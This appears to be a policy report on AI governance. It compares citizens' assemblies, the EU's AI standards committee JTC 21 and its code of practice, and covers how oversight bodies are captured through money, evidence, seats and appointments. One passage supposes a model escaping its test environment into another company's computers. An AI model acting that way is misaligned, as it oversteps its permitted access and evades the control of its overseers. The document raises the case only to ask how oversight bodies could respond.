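| People's Panel on AI, UK, November 2023: 11 people, one week, 7 recommendations | How to govern AI, in response to the summit | A global body that includes citizens; training for workers | A "black box" recorder for AI models |
| Australian health-care jury, March–April 2023: 30 people, 18 days, 15 recommendations | When to use AI to detect or diagnose disease | A charter run by an independent body; equal access; patient choice | Disclosure of training data and flaws; tests in real clinical conditions |
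| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025: 40 people, four days, 20 proposals (19 in the English text) | Members chose the issues | A federal AI office; help for people who lose jobs; a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs | A tamper-proof digital signature to prove that a human made a work |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026: 29 people, three weekends, 35 recommendations | How the county should use AI, if at all | Humans make final decisions; staff disclose AI-written replies | Regular audits; risk ratings for each system |

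Most of the recommendations concern values or institutions, even in Australia, where the question was fairly technical. The technical recommendations vary in quality. The Australian jurors wanted regulators to approve an AI system only if it performed at least as well as current practice, and wanted researchers to test it in realistic conditions. Carter and colleagues point out that published evaluations have often looked at overall accuracy and neglected bias, so the jurors identified a real weakness. But one of the jurors' four videos was about evidence-based medicine, so their recommendations are better evidence that lay people can apply expert advice than that they would have reached the same conclusions without it.

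The Swiss proposal for a digital signature is weaker. A signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a person wrote the contents, because anyone can sign a text that a chatbot wrote. The members reasonably wanted to know which works are made by people, and they were entitled to say so, but they needed an engineer to tell them that a signature would not show this.

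In Snohomish County, one group of members proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Citizens should decide how many errors the public tolerates. But under a single limit for every system, a clumsy translation counts as much as a bad prompt to a 911 operator, and a specialist could have helped by explaining what errors each system makes and what they lead to. The voting rule also mattered, because a recommendation that AI should assist employees and not replace whole departments got 79% support when it needed 80%. If all 29 members voted, it was one vote short.

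The county council promised in advance to receive the recommendations officially and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026. The Swiss organisers had no such promise and describe their proposals as a basis for further work.

None of the four set limits for frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for a global assembly to do something close to that. The essay argues that AI companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, which requires a witness all sides believe. Evaluators engaged by the companies and working to thresholds the companies wrote would not qualify. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might serve as that witness,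 though it would still depend on someone with technical access to tell it what the companies were doing.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that a worldwide in-person process would take years and may come too late. The essay proposes starting with a consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Online discussions would follow, and then assemblies that could replace the draft. Starting with chatbots would be faster, but it would give the companies control over how the public's views of them are collected and summarised. Landemore concedes that the chatbots could distort the result, because the values they appear to hold are often more extreme than those of the people whose views they would summarise.

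### Setting values, reviewing conduct and diagnosing failures

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these questions benefit from slow discussion. Xiyue considers them badly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because that requires speed and specialised knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share with a large group. For emergencies, Xiyue would have an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether the institutions involved had acted properly.

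If a model got out of its test environment and into another company's computers, engineers would have to read the logs and find and close the route it took, probably within hours. The Australian jury took 18 days, not counting recruitment, which would be too slow. But an assembly could have settled a year earlier whether, before anyone has confirmed the cause, a regulator may shut down a service that millions of people use.

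The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) broadly agrees that assemblies should concentrate on political and ethical questions. It adds that these can't be completely separated from technical ones, and that randomly selected people have a record of making good decisions even in highly technical fields. As evidence it cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded British programme, but gives no results from it.

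The Cambridge review board's rules for recombinant DNA research are stronger support, although the city manager chose the board's members rather than drawing them by lot. However, the board was choosing between courses of action that experts had already worked out. Tracing an unexplained failure is a different task, and the board's success is little evidence of whether briefed citizens could do it.

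However, briefed citizens can ask good technical questions. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the Snohomish assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that its members wanted to know whether a system could be wrong in a specific case, as well as how often it was wrong overall. He said he seldom heard such questions from people who buy technology for governments. Organisers could cheaply measure how far this ability extends by asking members to forecast a few AI test results before and after the briefing and scoring both sets of answers.

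Xiyue's division of labour seems right on present evidence, but an assembly asked about values in general terms can avoid difficult trade-offs. The Australian jury recommended continual evaluation to ensure that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, which hardly anyone would oppose, but did not say how many missed cancers would be acceptable in exchange for faster diagnosis. To get a usable risk threshold, organisers would have to present members with specific trade-offs and the best available estimates, and make them choose.

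The other complication arises when an assembly reviews a company's conduct. Whether the company behaved responsibly depends on what its staff knew and when, and on what the model did. If the company's engineers supply that account, the assembly will be judging the company's version of events. Independent investigators would have to establish the facts first, and the members would need the power to call witnesses whom neither the company nor the organisers had chosen.

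## Drafting rules among interested parties: technical standards bodies

Technical standards bodies invite everyone with an interest in a rule to help write it, including the companies that will have to follow it, whereas the Australian jury on AI in health care excluded anyone who worked on AI. The standards they produce are documents that set out an agreed way to make, test or manage something, from the thread on a screw to the records a software company keeps.

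European standards bodies are now writing standards for what the EU's AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assist the police. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the EU instead had independent experts draft a code of practice. The EU used both methods under the same law and at about the same time, so they are easier to compare than most institutions.

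### How a standard comes to count as compliance

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has six steps:

1. The Commission requests a standard. In May 2023 it asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI, and it revised the request in 2025. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.
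2. Experts in working groups write a draft by consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a major point. It does not require unanimity.
3. A public enquiry lets anyone comment on the draft through their national standards body.
4. The national bodies vote. Each takes its position from a "mirror committee" of its own members.
5. The Commission checks the result against the Act and its own request. For example, tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
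6. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is published, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it must show that its method is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard. National governments and the European Parliament can still object after publication.

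EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have, was the first AI Act standard to take legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October.

This system developed around physical products. A committee can say how quickly a toy may burn and how to test it. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Researchers cited in *Bias baked in*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, say no EU law had previously asked harmonised standards to do this. Under the Act, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable". The Commission tells drafters in its checklist not to interpret the law's requirements, but nobody can test whether a risk is acceptable until someone has decided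 what the word means. A committee writing technical requirements can therefore end up setting the risk threshold as well.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part, and found 143. The Commission's reply instead cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

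| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Task group's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Online search for participants | Survey of working-group experts |
| Companies | 54 people (38%) | Less than half, together with any other industry experts |
| Consultancies | 24 people (17%) | Not given separately |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 people (16%) | More than half, together with civil society, public authorities and "independents" |
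| Civil society | 13 people (9%) | Included in the row above |

The two results seem to contradict each other, since companies and consultancies make up 55% of the first count, but much depends on what "independent" means. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a form, while a researcher reading the same person's LinkedIn page would put them under consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had counted as independents, the non-industry share of the 143 would have risen from 45% to just over half.

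The counts also cover different people. In January 2025 the Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts, so the online search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, and the search was right about everyone it found, the true share for companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%. The questionnaire may also have missed people, and the Commission's reply doesn't include a response rate.

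Neither count is good enough to show who has the majority. Two months before the questionnaire went out, the European Commission conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In a later reply, it said that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC could settle this by asking every member to name their employer.

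### Why headcount is a poor guide to influence

Even an accurate count would not distinguish people who attend occasionally from those who write the text. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. Large companies can pay someone to do that writing.

Companies can also send several people. The group found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21, four from IBM and two from Amazon. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's national body and speak through each delegation. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Seven such people add little more independent judgement than one, just as averaging the estimates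 of experts who make identical errors does not improve the result. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed.

Consultants make influence harder to trace because they do not have to name their clients. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had more than one representative on the committee. Some of the group's sources suspected that big companies hired consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office, but the rules make this suspicion impossible to check.

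The most useful advantage may be having a draft ready. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that the work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and everyone else then spends their time proposing changes to that text. If the standard ends up close to the policy, complying costs the company less.

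Most of this evidence comes from interviews, several of them anonymous, by an organisation that opposes corporate lobbying. But JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups. Industry also had more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and national committees hold the votes. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

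### Who pays for the other side

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part to represent interests that might otherwise be absent. They can join discussions and comment on drafts but cannot vote. The EU helps fund them, and the Commission's reply lists their average annual grants.

| Organisation | Interest | Average grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
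| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants come to about €4.2 million a year, but they cover the organisations' standards work on every kind of product. The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets their costs. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

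Still, the money has bought more than token participation. A small-business representative runs the group that produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to that standard from the beginning. Other organisations can also comment on drafts, and Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including ANEC, the ETUC and the European network of equality bodies. None of them can outvote the national bodies, so their influence depends on persuading people in the working groups before the text reaches a vote.

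### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best test of who prevails on JTC 21 is a dispute that the large companies appear to have lost. In 2023, ISO and the IEC, the worldwide standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, big technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. That would have let companies that sell worldwide follow one standard everywhere. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

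The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and found that it did not fit the Act, mainly because the standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's approach, a company that discovered its recruitment software was rejecting qualified women could weigh the harm to them against the profit from selling the software. The standard also covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates particular products.

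ISO/IEC 42001 also had practical gaps. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with the Act's list of duties for providers and found nothing on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning how to comply with the Act. JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through the international text line by line and keeping what it could.

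Wider membership seems to have helped here. The expert who described the dispute said that nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21, and people who knew both committees considered the European one more diverse. But the same expert said the problem became visible in "a regulatory frame". JTC 21 had a law to compare the standard with, and a Commission that could refuse the result. A committee of only company engineers might have noticed the mismatch if it had faced the same test. The membership and the law probably both helped, because outsiders had a reason to object and the law meant that the others could not ignore them.

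### Conflicts of interest and the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for public lists of members' affiliations, disclosure of consultants' clients, publication of minutes and a better balance of interests.

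The Commission replied that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a serious argument against excluding companies, because the people who build AI systems often know best whether a proposed test can be carried out on a real one. But requiring disclosure would not deprive the committee of that expertise. An IBM engineer can still contribute it when readers know that IBM pays the engineer's salary. Members of Britain's fertility regulator have to declare an interest in a licence, and the regulator still gets expert advice.

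The Commission gave different reasons against disclosure. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that sell their standards, so releasing preparatory documents could harm them commercially. Their code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who else took part. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling does not cover drafts, which are not yet law, or minutes, which never become law. In her April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

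Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to include more of civil society. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

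The Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, not whether JTC 21 is balanced, so the finding doesn't settle the disputed headcount. The Commission's review of the drafts is a real safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all of them and found problems, including with their scope and level of detail. But reviewers can reject a bad clause more easily than they can notice that somebody talked the committee out of a good one. Minutes would help them notice. A change in the law may be the surest remedy, and the Commission's proposal for a new regulation on standardisation provides an opportunity to make one. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the proposal from the software industry's point of view.

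### Delay

CEN and CENELEC were due to adopt the AI standards by April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The deadline moved to August 2025 and then, as Smith reported, into 2026. The first standard arrived about fifteen months after the original deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory says the fight over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

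The law has also been delayed. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and it is now expected to take full effect in 2028 instead of 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. The Commission had proposed the postponement largely because the standards were not ready. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees thought that large companies had deliberately prolonged the standards work. They offered no proof, and uncertainty about the rules also hurts companies. But when a law is postponed until its standards are ready, committee members who oppose the law benefit from delaying the standards.

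Research on internet standards supports the idea that commercial stakes slow committees down. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the technical rules that let computers communicate online. Anyone can join its discussions. It became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe measured how commercial each working group was by the share of participants using company e-mail addresses, and found that more commercial groups took longer to agree.

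That could simply mean that companies joined the groups with the hardest problems. Simcoe therefore looked at the Task Force's informational documents, which go through a similar process but do not become standards. Company participation did not slow those down in the same way. The delay seems to have come from arguments about who would gain from a standard, rather than from the difficulty of the engineering or the number of people involved. The study did not directly test the effect of lay members, who were scarce in these groups. If its explanation is right, though, a lay member with no commercial stake, such as a public health nurse, should delay a committee less than a second company with a rival product.

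### When the parties cannot agree, or agree on little

Do Not Track was a technically trivial standard that failed. Under it, a browser would send each site a short signal asking it not to track the user. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, opened a working group on it in 2011 and brought in browser makers, advertisers, researchers and privacy campaigners.

The members agreed on how to send the signal but not on what a website should do when it received it. Privacy campaigners wanted sites to stop collecting most data about the user. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted adverts but wanted to keep much of the data. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to switch the signal on by default in its browser, advertisers objected that the signal no longer expressed the user's choice. In 2013 a leading privacy researcher, Jonathan Mayer, resigned from the group,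 and the main US advertising alliance walked out soon afterwards. The group closed in January 2019 without a finished standard, and few websites had ever honoured the signal.

More engineers would not have helped, because the dispute was about how much privacy people were entitled to. Broad membership was not the only cause of the failure, since advertisers earned money from tracking and would lose nothing if talks collapsed. California legislators settled the question that had divided the working group. The state's privacy law obliges many businesses to respect Global Privacy Control, a later signal that works in much the same way, and in 2022 the state obtained a $1.2 million settlement from the retailer Sephora in a case that involved ignoring the signal.

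The AI Act gives the EU a similar fallback. If the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It said in February that it was not planning to, and as long as that is true, the threat puts little pressure on anyone at JTC 21.

ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on the social responsibility of organisations, shows that a very broad group can reach agreement. ISO sorted participants into six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category for service, support, research and others. Each country could nominate up to six experts, one from each category, so industry could not fill a delegation. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part over five years. In the final vote, 93% of the national bodies that voted yes or no were in favour, though the United States and India were among the five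 against.

But ISO 26000 contains only guidance, not requirements, and no one can be certified as complying with it. ISO had decided this before the drafting group first met, so it was not a result of balancing the categories. The wide agreement probably depended on that decision, since a government or an employer had less reason to fight a non-binding text. ISO 26000 is therefore good evidence that quotas by interest can work as a procedure, but not that they would survive a dispute over binding requirements. The mixed category also had the same weakness as "independents" in the JTC 21 questionnaire, because it could include consultants whose clients were in industry.

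### A code that independent experts drafted

The EU separated drafting from commenting in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs wrote the drafts. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners, signed up to take part and commented on them.

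Companies that provide the models had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Most participants dealt with the chairs through written comments and large online meetings, where few of them could speak. Corporate Europe Observatory's report went too far in predicting that the companies would do most of the work and that the process would be at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21, since the companies never drafted the text, but its complaint about unequal access was fair.

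The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025, so readers could see what had changed, which they cannot easily do with a JTC 21 draft. For example, the first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of further risks that providers might consider. Civil society groups protested. The final code kept four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

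Companies had wanted a shorter list, so this could reflect their influence. Another explanation is legal, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. The drafts show what the chairs changed but not whose argument persuaded them. A record of the company workshops would have helped to answer that.

The code took a little over nine months from the opening meeting, compared with more than three years from the Commission's request to the first JTC 21 standard. The code was faster partly because its chairs did not need consensus. They could hear an objection, reject it and move on, as the IPCC's lead authors can with review comments. The code is also voluntary, which lowers the stakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although the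 Act's own obligations apply to all of them.

The code also weakens the Commission's case against strict conflict-of-interest rules. The Commission argued that such rules would deprive JTC 21 of technical expertise, but for the code it chose drafters independent of the companies and obtained the companies' knowledge through comments and workshops. That was feasible for one document. JTC 21 has several dozen items on its programme, and thirteen part-time experts could not have drafted them all.

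## How bodies are captured and what broad membership changes

Someone can try to steer an oversight body by paying its members, supplying the evidence they rely on, filling enough of the seats, or choosing who sits in them. Closing one of these routes to capture can leave others open. The EU, for example, kept AI companies from drafting its code of practice, but its AI Office chose the people who did. Broad membership affects each route differently.

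### Money and careers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no financial ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with such an interest would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, or about an 83% chance on the same assumption.

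Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable bias. Perhaps loyalties to rival companies cancel out, or an expert whom several companies want to hire can risk displeasing one of them.

The study does not show that the money changed anyone's vote, because a company would naturally invite people who already thought well of its drug onto its advisory board. Two earlier studies with less data found no significant relationship between financial ties and votes, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a link in the opposite direction under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise,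 explained their votes better than conflicts did. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that ties to industry may go together with relevant expertise. The European Commission made the same argument against strict conflict-of-interest rules for JTC 21.

Adding lay members may not protect a committee from industry influence. Few of them have consulting contracts with drug companies, but some are active in advocacy organisations that those companies fund. FDA committees normally include a consumer representative and a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the organisation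 had taken money from the company whose product was under review. On the committee for nervous-system drugs, consumer representatives had industry-funded affiliations at 89% of meetings.

The representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and gives examples more relevant to scientists, such as gifts of research materials. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the affiliations affected votes. But the FDA had designed its rules around scientists' conflicts, and the representatives' conflicts were of a different kind. An AI oversight body that recruited lay members from campaign groups would have to ask who funds the groups as well as who pays the members.

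Career prospects can influence people much as payments do. A machine-learning researcher might hope to work for one of the companies later, while a retired nurse would not. But the nurse might want another term on the body, and would then have a reason to please whoever appoints its members.

### Evidence that the company supplies

A panel member with no financial ties to a company can still depend on it for facts. Suppose a company reports that 2 out of 100 novices completed a dangerous laboratory procedure with its model's help, but the test gave them too little time and the true figure is 20. If five new lay members rely on that report, they will estimate something close to 2, as will the experts already on the panel, so adding them brings almost no independence. Lay members may even be easier to mislead, because a specialist is more likely to notice that the test was too short.

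Better access to evidence would help more than extra members. Staff who can read the raw test records could find out how long the novices had. A right to test the model would let the body run a longer trial, although it would need staff or contractors. Experts who disagree with the company could explain to lay members why the result might be wrong, and lay members could then ask each side to answer the other. The Cambridge review board had some of these advantages, since it could hire its own consultants.

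Hearing from more members of the public does not necessarily provide independent evidence. PharmaVoice reports an analysis of 1,481 public testimonies given at FDA committee meetings over nine years, 43% of them by speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest. Disclosure was voluntary, so the true share may be higher. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect their votes. But it found that the odds of giving favourable testimony were consistently higher for speakers with financial conflicts, at 3.0 to 6.1 times those for other speakers.

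Many of these speakers were probably sincere. A patient whose travel the company paid for may support the drug because it worked. But companies are less likely to pay for patients whom the drug failed to attend, so the testimony is biased overall. Lay members could be especially vulnerable to this bias because they may give personal stories more weight than statistics.

American medical boards, the state bodies that license and discipline doctors, took more disciplinary action when they had more staff. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared changes within 65 boards between 1993 and 2003. Each additional full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 0.28 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors a year, about 4% of the average. When a board gained the power to discipline doctors without consulting other parts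 of the state government, the number rose by 1.66, or 23.5%. More discipline is not always better, but these boards had a history of doing too little, disciplining about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s.

### Weight of numbers

Suppose a 15-seat body needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, to restrict a model. If six members are allied with the company, only nine others remain, so the six can block any restriction without persuading anyone else.

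| Body | Allies of the company | Votes needed | Other members voting | Can the allies block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seats | 6 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 15 seats | 5 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 15 seats, one other member absent | 5 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| 18 seats | 6 | 12 | 12 | No |
| 18 seats | 7 | 12 | 11 | Yes |

Adding three independent members to the original body removes the block, but only if all twelve non-allies vote together. If one of the three new members is an ally, the block remains. Members who look independent of each other may not be. For example, employees of one company sat in several national delegations on the EU's AI standards committee.

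The outcome that applies when a vote fails matters as much as how many members each side has. If a 15-member body needs ten votes to *permit* a release, six allies cannot force one through, and any six sceptics can stop it. A two-thirds rule therefore favours the default outcome, whether that is release or delay.

Professional licensing boards show what happens when the regulated group has most of the seats. About 85% of the more than 1,700 American boards must by law have a majority of practitioners, according to *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes much licensing. Practitioners on these boards can benefit personally from making it harder for competitors to enter the profession.

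Some evidence suggests that boards dominated by practitioners make licensing stricter. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) found that qualifying for a cosmetology licence took 50 days longer than the national average in the eight states whose boards it rated as most captured. But states that favour strict licensing may also be the ones that give practitioners more seats. Arizona, Arkansas and California were among the few states whose boards had a majority of public members.

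Giving the public a few seats seems to achieve less. Law and Hansen found no significant relationship between the share of outside members on a medical board and how often it disciplined doctors. No board in their data had an outside majority, and outsiders held between 10% and 30% of the seats on most boards, so the study provides little evidence about what a lay majority would do. Law and Hansen believe boards usually needed near-unanimity, which would have given even a minority some power.

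An older study they cite, by Dolan and Urban, used data from 1960 to 1977 and found that greater participation by non-physicians did increase discipline. The results may differ because the first outsiders on a lenient board have more effect than later additions to a stricter one, but the studies also used different methods and measures of discipline.

A Virginia case described in *Public Members* suggests how a minority of public members can influence a board. A doctor's patients had received only some of their medication. The physicians on the board at first thought the lapse was not terrible, but the public members were much more shocked. Leming, a physician on the board, was so impressed that he lobbied for more public seats, and in 2001 the state increased them from two out of 17 to four out of 18. This is one person's recollection of a good experience, but it shows public members questioning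 how serious an offence was, a judgement that did not require medical training.

Public members also have to attend meetings. The Badger Institute, a conservative think tank in Wisconsin, reviewed minutes from the state's boards and found that their few public members were often absent. The third row of the table shows that a single absence can restore a block the membership rules were supposed to prevent.

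### Control of appointments

None of these protections helps much if one politician can choose and replace the members. Three American cases show different ways of using that power.

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001. His order called for members from science, medicine, law, philosophy, theology and other fields, but did not say how many should come from each. In 2002 the council voted 10–7 for a moratorium on cloning human embryos for research. The cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May were among the seven who would have allowed such research under regulation. In February 2004, after their terms had expired, the White House replaced Blackburn and May with a neurosurgeon and two political scientists.

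Blackburn said she had lost her place because she disagreed with the administration. The chairman, Leon Kass, denied that politics was involved and said the council was moving on to subjects that needed different expertise. Both explanations were consistent with the membership rule, because the council still had scientists, doctors and scholars from the humanities and was formally as multidisciplinary as before.

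The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went much further with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), whose recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. On 9 June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that appointments used to take about two years, with wide outreach and a detailed review of candidates. Kennedy announced the first replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics, two days after the dismissals.

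The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, formed a new Climate Working Group in 2025 without having to dismiss anyone. Its five scientists "contradicted established research", according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). The group worked in private and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, submitted its report to the Environmental Protection Agency in May 2025. The administration was preparing to repeal the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), a campaign group, alleged that Wright had chosen every member for their scepticism about climate science.

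### What "fairly balanced" means in court

Opponents challenged both 2025 committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it has to perform.

In the vaccine case, Judge Brian Murphy first refused to dismiss the lawsuit because he thought it plausible that the new committee was unfairly balanced towards vaccine sceptics, as Fierce Pharma's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward* reported in January 2026. On 16 March he suspended 13 of the 15 appointments then in force, along with the new committee's votes, this time mainly because the committee lacked expertise. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a cardiologist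 and an emergency physician, who may have been excellent in their own fields.

Murphy held that fair balance depends on the committee's job and does not mean equal numbers of supporters and opponents. He also held that a committee whose members lack the relevant expertise cannot represent the range of opinion among people who have it. He gave weight to the rushed appointments and to the committee's charter, which listed the kinds of knowledge its members should have.

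The order was preliminary, and the government has appealed the suspension of the appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue for the government that Murphy examined members' credentials one by one without identifying a legal standard. They say this approach would let judges vet advisers throughout the government. In their view, an appointment has no legal consequences of its own, so a court should instead review the decisions officials make on a committee's advice. The government had also argued that any suspension should cover only as many members as needed to correct the imbalance.

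The appeals court heard the case on 6 October. One judge said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. No ruling had been reported by early December, so Murphy's interpretation may not last.

His order also left the committee without enough members to meet, which shows that a court can stop a captured body from acting without giving the public a working one. Woodward and Zorn warned that nobody could add a newly licensed flu vaccine to the schedule in the meantime. Zorn said at the hearing that Kennedy could not get the committee working again because a court might block new appointments too, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026).

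The climate case did less to define balance. The Justice Department stopped contesting the claim that the government had broken the law, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, so Judge William Young did not have to decide what a fair mix of climate scientists would be. His judgment of 30 January 2026, eight months after the group submitted its report, declared that the act applied to the group. He considered the harm from the secrecy remedied once the government had released the group's records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

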